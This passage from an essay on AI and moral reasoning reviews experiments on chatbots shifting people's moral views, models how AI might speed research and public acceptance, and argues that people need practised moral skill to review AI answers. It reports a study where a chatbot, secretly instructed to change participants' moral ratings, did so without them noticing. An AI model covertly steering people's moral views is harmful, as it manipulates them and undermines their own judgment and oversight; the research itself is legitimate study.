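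In the third experiment, the AI advised 663 people to choose the selfish option and gave them sensible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none. Across those two groups, answers moved about 8 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way.

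Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. This is plausible, but the version without reasons still restated the dilemma, including the extra $100, so participants could easily have supplied the obvious reason themselves. The experiment also can't show what people would do about a question that matters to them as much as meat matters to Eleanor.

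### When acceptance takes longer than research

A moral discovery usually changes little until many people accept it. Suppose it takes 10 years of research to establish that eating meat is wrong, and another 20 for the public to accept this and change its habits and laws. If AI made the research 100 times faster, the research would take about five weeks, but the whole process would still take just over 20 years. By Amdahl's law, even instant research would make the process only 1.5 times as fast.

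| What AI speeds up | Research finished | Public accepts the result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | year 10 | year 30 |
| research, 100 times | year 0.1 | year 20.1 |
| acceptance, 2 times | year 10 | year 20 |
| both | year 0.1 | year 10.1 |

Doubling the speed of acceptance therefore helps about as much as making research 100 times faster.

With the same figures, starting the public debate early helps more than starting the philosophy early. If the AI arrives in five years and everyone waits for it, the public accepts the answer in about year 25. Philosophers who work on the question until the AI arrives bring that date forward by less than three weeks. If people instead start debating the treatment of animals now, and a year of debate before the answer arrives does half as much for acceptance as a year afterwards, the public accepts the answer about two and a half years sooner.

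AI could speed up acceptance without changing anyone's moral views, for example by helping to develop cheap meat substitutes. It could also explain the argument to millions of people at once and answer each person's objections. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, contrasts transmission, which gives the listener second-hand knowledge, with propagation, which leaves the listener with first-hand knowledge. An AI tutor that helped Eleanor work through the argument herself would be propagating knowledge. But a tutor may not be able to give her everything she needs. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills for leaving out the importance of first-hand experience, and faster AI would not shorten a visit to a pig farm.

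Experiments suggest that AI can persuade people on moral questions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one arguing from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Each group moved towards its own chatbot's principles. Straight after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured the best consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the change carried over to people's views on contentious social policies.

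Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the principles. The effect on policy views supports their interpretation, since applying a principle to a new case resembles one of the abilities Hills describes. But the method worked for two principles that often conflict, so its success is no evidence of which is right.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a chatbot could make the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. Fifty-three participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to change some of their ratings. Where it argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8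 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation, which Teng and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants hadn't noticed its influence.

The study is small. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but the researchers report that additional checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. Persuasion may also depend on the argument and the format. In Wolff's doctoral dissertation, AI advice based on moral rules changed people's choices about as much as human advice did, but utilitarian advice had little effect.

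These results suggest two tests of whether a campaign about meat has spread understanding. The first is whether the same methods would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. If so, the public's agreement is no evidence that the AI was right, and someone else with a similar AI could reverse it. The second is whether people can apply the reasoning to new cases. Someone who understands why pigs' suffering matters should be able to say whether the same reason applies to fish, and what evidence about fish would change the answer. None of these experiments asked participants to apply their reasoning to a new case.

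### Losing the skill to judge

If people leave moral questions to AI for decades, they may become worse at moral reasoning. Sliwa compares learning a moral concept to learning to read X-rays, where people have to see many cases before they can tell disease from harmless blotches. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, attributes the problem to repeated deference, so a single question to the AI would matter much less than a lifelong habit. Advice can also teach, as when a junior doctor asks a supervisor about a difficult X-ray. The doctor may read the next one better, but only if they keep reading X-rays themselves.

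People need some of this skill even to ask for help. Eleanor had to notice a moral question about meat before she could ask anyone about it. Hills quotes the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but can recognise only blatant cases. He should believe the women he knows when they point out subtler ones, but on his own he might never think to ask. An AI could raise such issues unprompted, though people would still have to decide which ones to take seriously.

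Someone might reply that only the resulting actions matter. It makes no difference to a pig why Eleanor stopped eating pork. Sliwa writes that "what matters is that we do the right thing." On this view, losing moral skill is no worse than losing the ability to do long division, as long as the AI's answers are good.

Even on this view, the skill is useful for catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose that when people review the AI's answers to yes-or-no moral questions, practised reviewers catch half of its errors, out-of-practice reviewers catch a tenth, and both groups wrongly overrule 2% of its correct answers.

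| Errors by the AI alone | After review by practised people | After review by people out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, practised people improve the results and unpractised people make them slightly worse. When it is wrong only 1% of the time, both groups do harm by interfering. If c is the share of errors that reviewers catch and f is the share of correct answers they overrule, review helps only while the AI's error rate is above

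f/(c + f)

which is about 4% for the practised group and 17% for the other.

So someone who cares only about outcomes should want people to keep practising until the AI makes very few mistakes, and could then accept the loss of the skill. But it is hard to know when that point has come, because nobody can measure the AI's error rate in ethics without judging some of its answers, and people who have stopped practising may be unable to do that. Howell notes that we rely on many experts without first proving that they are reliable, and that demanding proof for every source would leave us knowing almost nothing. That may be good enough for Eleanor's dinner, but it is much less reassuring when a whole society is about to hand over its decisions.

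Only some people have to keep the skill. A few thousand could go on working through moral problems without AI and test each new AI against their own judgment, and everyone else could rely on their reports. Eleanor would still be deferring, but to people who could explain why they trusted the AI. The group would have to keep training new members throughout the wait, even when the AI seemed to do everything better.
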